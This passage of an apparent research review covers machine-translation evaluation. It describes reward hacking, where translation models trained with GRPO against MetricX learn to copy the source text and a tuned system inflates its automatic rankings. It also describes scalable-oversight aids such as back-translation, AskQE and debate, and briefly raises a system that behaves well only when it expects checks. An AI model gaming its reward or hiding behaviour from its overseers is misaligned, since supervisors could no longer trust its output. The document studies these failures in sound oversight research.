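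MetricX was a reasonable choice because it had agreed with annotators best on the 2025 data, with a correlation of about 0.5 even among the best translations. In the 2026 references, the correlation was −0.12 overall and +0.07 on text-only documents. Some of that drop is due to selection, because once a program has kept only high-scoring candidates, much of the remaining variation in their scores is error. A judge that did well on last year's data can therefore be almost useless for checking output it selected.

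A cruder form of supervision, choosing translations by which models were generally stronger, would have worked better than using a metric to score each translation. Kanojia and colleagues estimate that always keeping a translation from GPT-5.5 or Gemini would have raised the average from 75.9 to about 81.3, although they offer this only as a rough figure.

The machine-made references still worked for ranking systems. On segments that also had a from-scratch human translation, chrF rankings of 30 systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.83 using the machine-made references and 0.82 using the human ones. Many poor individual choices can still produce a good ranking if they don't favour particular systems.

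Selection is also safer when all the candidates are good. Wu and colleagues used an LLM judge to choose among translations by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their entry was one of the six strong systems in the comparison. Because both models were strong, a bad choice probably lowered quality only slightly. Measuring how much the judge helped would require human scores for the translations it rejected.

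### Automatic and human rankings in 2025

In 2025, some competitors trained their systems on the kinds of scores that WMT used for its first ranking. The organisers produced that ranking before the human evaluation by averaging five scorers equally: MetricX, XCOMET, CometKiwi, and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, both using the GEMBA prompt. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the ranking might favour systems that had used metrics in training or to choose their output. They had included the LLM judges partly to reduce this bias, but some competitors had also used the GEMBA prompt as a training reward.

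Shy-hunyuan-MT, with 7 billion parameters, is the clearest case. Its developers trained it with rewards from XCOMET and GEMBA run on DeepSeek V3. It came first in the automatic ranking in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also evaluated. Annotators scored it highest among the machine systems in only one of those 15, English–Korean. Its median place in their ranking was fourth, and it came seventh in Japanese and thirteenth in Egyptian Arabic.

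The automatic ranking exaggerated the model's lead, but fourth place is still excellent for such a small model, so these results don't show that training against metrics made it worse. Kocmi and colleagues say only that its training may explain the difference. They found similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or selection.

Tuning cannot explain every discrepancy. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for Maasai, although that ranking used only a version of chrF, which is not among the rewards that Kocmi and colleagues list for the system. In English–Chinese, Claude 4 rose from twelfth of the 18 evaluated systems in the automatic ranking to third in the human one. The metrics may undervalue the way some general language models translate.

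Egyptian Arabic shows how several judges can make the same mistake:

| System | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX error (lower is better) | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | 5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Algharb | 0.645 | 0.328 | 6.5 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 3.2 |
| Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | 8.5 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
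| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | 7.8 | 78.4 | 84.1 | 77.0 |

Annotators gave the first two systems scores near zero, probably because they wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. All three trained metrics ranked those two above the others, and Command A gave its highest score to Algharb. GPT-4.1 ranked the two usable systems first, but it still gave the unusable ones about 75 points. Training a system on such scores would do little to make it write Egyptian Arabic.

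The automatic ranking also helped decide which systems people would score. WMT could afford human scoring for about 18 systems per language pair, and the rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. If the metrics badly underrated a system, annotators might never have seen its translations. An organiser who uses a cheap judge as a filter should therefore also send annotators translations from a few randomly chosen rejected systems.

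### Training translators on a judge's scores

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained translation models with MetricX as the supervisor and no reference translations. They began by documenting faults that the metric missed. In one example, an English sentence about gymnastics was to be translated into Chinese. MetricX estimated an error of only 2.36 points out of 25 for a Korean translation, 3.08 for an English paraphrase, and 2.05 for a Chinese version with an invented ending. XCOMET gave the Korean version 97.9 out of 100.

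A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can turn such blind spots into habits. The model produces several translations of the same text, and each one gets

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose three real attempts at a translation get rewards of −3, −4 and −5, and a fourth output repeats the source and gets a perfect 0. The average is −3 and the standard deviation is about 1.9, so the copy's advantage is +1.6 and the others have 0, −0.5 and −1.1. The model therefore learns to copy the source.

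Liu and colleagues found that in some language directions, models trained on the metric's scores repeated the source text instead of translating it. Other metrics may not share this weakness. In a test by Kocmi and colleagues, CometKiwi's average score was 0.23 for untranslated source texts and 0.55 for reference translations.

To fix the reward, Liu and colleagues first added a score for how completely the words of the source and the translation matched in meaning. This penalised omissions and additions, but it could reward a model for copying words from the source. They therefore added an automatic language check, which gave any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. The check had trouble with text that mixed two languages, so they added another program to detect and mask the foreign words.

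The repaired reward improved translations by LLaMAX3-8B, an open model, whose average score from Gemini 3 Flash rose from 57.3 to 67.0 over more than 1,400 language directions. Gemini was not part of the reward, so this is better evidence than the model's improved MetricX score. The gain was less clear for Qwen3-8B. When it translated into English, its estimated MetricX error fell from 6.18 to 5.84, but its BLEU score, where higher is better, fell from 29.2 to 28.6. BLEU is a weak measure of quality, so the translations may not have become worse, but a developer should have people check a case like this.

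Other researchers also check their models with judges not used in training. In *PEGRL* (2026), both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro preferred the new system to an earlier one, and its score also improved on XCOMET, a metric not used in its training. The paper acknowledges that this does not fully rule out gains specific to certain metrics. *GRRM* (2026) reports gains over its starting model from an LLM judge and from MetricX. On translation into English, however, a rival model, SeedX-PPO, generally scored higher on the trained metric BLEURT, while the new model often matched or beat it according to the LLM judge. The improvements are therefore unlikely to be illusory, but the judges may still share a blind spot, as they did in Egyptian Arabic.

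*RIVAL* trains the translator and the judge in alternation, so that the judge can learn from the translator's latest output. This makes the judge's old weaknesses harder to exploit, but the updated judge still needs a reliable source of correction. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) studies the simpler mistake of choosing translations with one metric and then evaluating them with the same metric or a related one. According to Liu and colleagues, it found that this severely distorts scores for individual translations and makes them agree less with human judgements.

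### Help for a supervisor who knows less

Someone who can't read the target language can still check a translation in some ways. The oldest aid is back-translation, translating the output back into the source language, preferably with a different system. Suppose a German railway manager who knows no English receives the translation "The night train to Vienna is delayed today". Another system translates it back into German, and the manager sees *verspätet* (delayed) where the original had *fällt aus* (is cancelled).

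Back-translation can also hide errors. The Czech translation that wrongly made two male nurses female would come back into English as "nurses", exactly matching the source. If the system had left the sentence in English, it might come back unchanged and look perfect. Any error the second system adds will count against a correct translation. Because a literal translation tends to come back closer to the original wording than a free one, the method may favour stiff prose. These examples don't show how often the method succeeds or fails.

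*AskQE* (2025) checks meaning instead of comparing wording. It is designed for a supervisor who needs a translation into a language they don't understand. A program writes questions about the source, answers them once from the source and once from the translation, and compares the answers. For the train notice, it might ask whether the train will run today. The answer is "no" from the source and "yes, but late" from the faulty translation, a difference the manager can understand and act on.

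The method detected critical errors in a test set covering five language pairs. On a separate set of translations with naturally occurring errors, it correlated better with human judgements than other quality-estimation metrics did. It also led to better decisions about whether to accept a translation, and it gives the user a specific reason for doubt. But the method can only find errors that its questions cover. To catch the mistake about the nurses, the program would have to ask whether they are men or women, which requires it to detect the difficulty first. Models that wrote their own verification rules had the same problem.

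Another proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposite verdicts and a less capable judge decides between them. One might claim that *fällt aus* means "is delayed", and the other could refute this by quoting a dictionary. The manager doesn't need to know English well to check the entry. Debate should work best when a short piece of evidence can settle the dispute. It helps less if the models disagree about whether a sentence sounds natural, or if both make the same mistake and neither points it out.

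Part of Kanojia and colleagues' work bears on this, although the judges did not answer one another as they would in a debate. GPT-5.5 acted as a second supervisor and could revise the first program's choices. It was given the source, the best three candidates, their metric scores and the verdicts of the two selection programs, and it left 21 of the 154 flagged documents in the wrong language. When it was also given the errors that xCOMET had marked, it left 24. The researchers then used a new prompt to name the language most likely to be confused with the target and warn that the metrics could reward fluent text in the wrong language. Only 19 flagged documents remained in the whole set, and 18 of them were Indonesian texts, which the identifier tended to mistake for Malay.

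GPT-5.5 is a far more capable translator than any of these metrics, yet their assessments did not reliably lead it to correct their worst mistake. A new prompt with a specific warning nearly eliminated the real cases. That prompt also asked for minimal edits, but GPT-5.5 still rewrote more than 98% of the documents to fix a fault in fewer than 5%. A debate between judges might likewise draw attention to a serious error or hide it among minor complaints.

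### How far the lesson extends

Zouhar and colleagues based their verification rules on the view that judging a translation expertly often takes the same skill as producing one. Extending their argument from translation to AI systems that write software or do research is an inference, but a reasonable one if supervisors in those fields have to understand the work as well as its author does.

Judging work depends less on being able to do it when the question is narrow. A language identifier can't translate a word, but it caught translations in the wrong language that three much more sophisticated metrics had rated highly. A supervisor can therefore be far weaker than a system overall and still check one aspect of its work reliably.

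*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) gives another reason to think the lesson extends further. The paper argues that researchers who build metrics and those who build reward models, the judges that developers use to train general language models, should learn from each other. On the hard translation questions in a benchmark for reward models, the metric CometKiwi, then three years old and small by current standards, did about as well as the two leading models on German and beat them on Chinese. Yet a larger version of CometKiwi did little better than chance when Kanojia and colleagues had it order pairs of translations. A good benchmark result doesn't guarantee that a judge will be useful for selecting among strong systems.

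The comparison is also open to doubt, because translation makes supervision look too easy in one respect and too hard in another. Someone who knows both languages can check a translation line by line against the source, but a supervisor reviewing months of research may have no such text to compare it with, and an early error may affect everything that follows. On the other hand, a computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof, while no comparable test can certify a translation.

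A more serious difference is that supervisors don't have to assume a translation system is trying to deceive them. A model that learns to copy its source does so whether or not anyone is looking, so a language check or a random sample will expose it. A system that behaved well only when it expected a check could pass both. We can therefore learn about mistakes and the side effects of training from the translation experiments, but not whether the same safeguards would work against deliberate concealment.

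Some of the disagreement is also about taste. Kocmi and colleagues note that low ranks for human translations could partly reflect annotators' preferences in style or vocabulary. Zouhar and colleagues describe a case from WMT 2026 where four Czech versions of a short quotation received human scores from 70 to 100, and the version with the lowest human score had the highest automatic score. They consider most of the marked errors to be subjective preferences. A better expert can settle whether the source says a train is late or cancelled, but not which of two acceptable phrasings everyone should prefer. Results about clear errors, such as the wrong language, are therefore a better guide to other kinds of supervision than small differences in average scores.

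One could also argue that these failures show little more than the weakness of particular metrics. Kanojia and colleagues call their pipeline sound and blame the score it optimised. Recent LLM judges rank translations much better than trained metrics do, so using them instead may prevent many of the failures. But a stronger judge helps most with systems weaker than itself, so the hardest part of scalable oversight, supervising systems stronger than the judge, remains unsolved.

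Kanojia and colleagues suggest an order for trusting evidence that depends less on having the strongest judge. Exact checks come first, such as whether a translated web page has kept all its elements. Language identification comes next, with a manual check for pairs of languages that the program tends to confuse. Human judgements from earlier years can help choose a method, but they can't supply a score for new work. Average metric scores are useful only after these checks remove the worst candidates, and individual error marks should only break ties. A supervisor of AI-written software could plausibly use the same order by requiring the code to compile and pass its tests before asking any judge whether the design is good.
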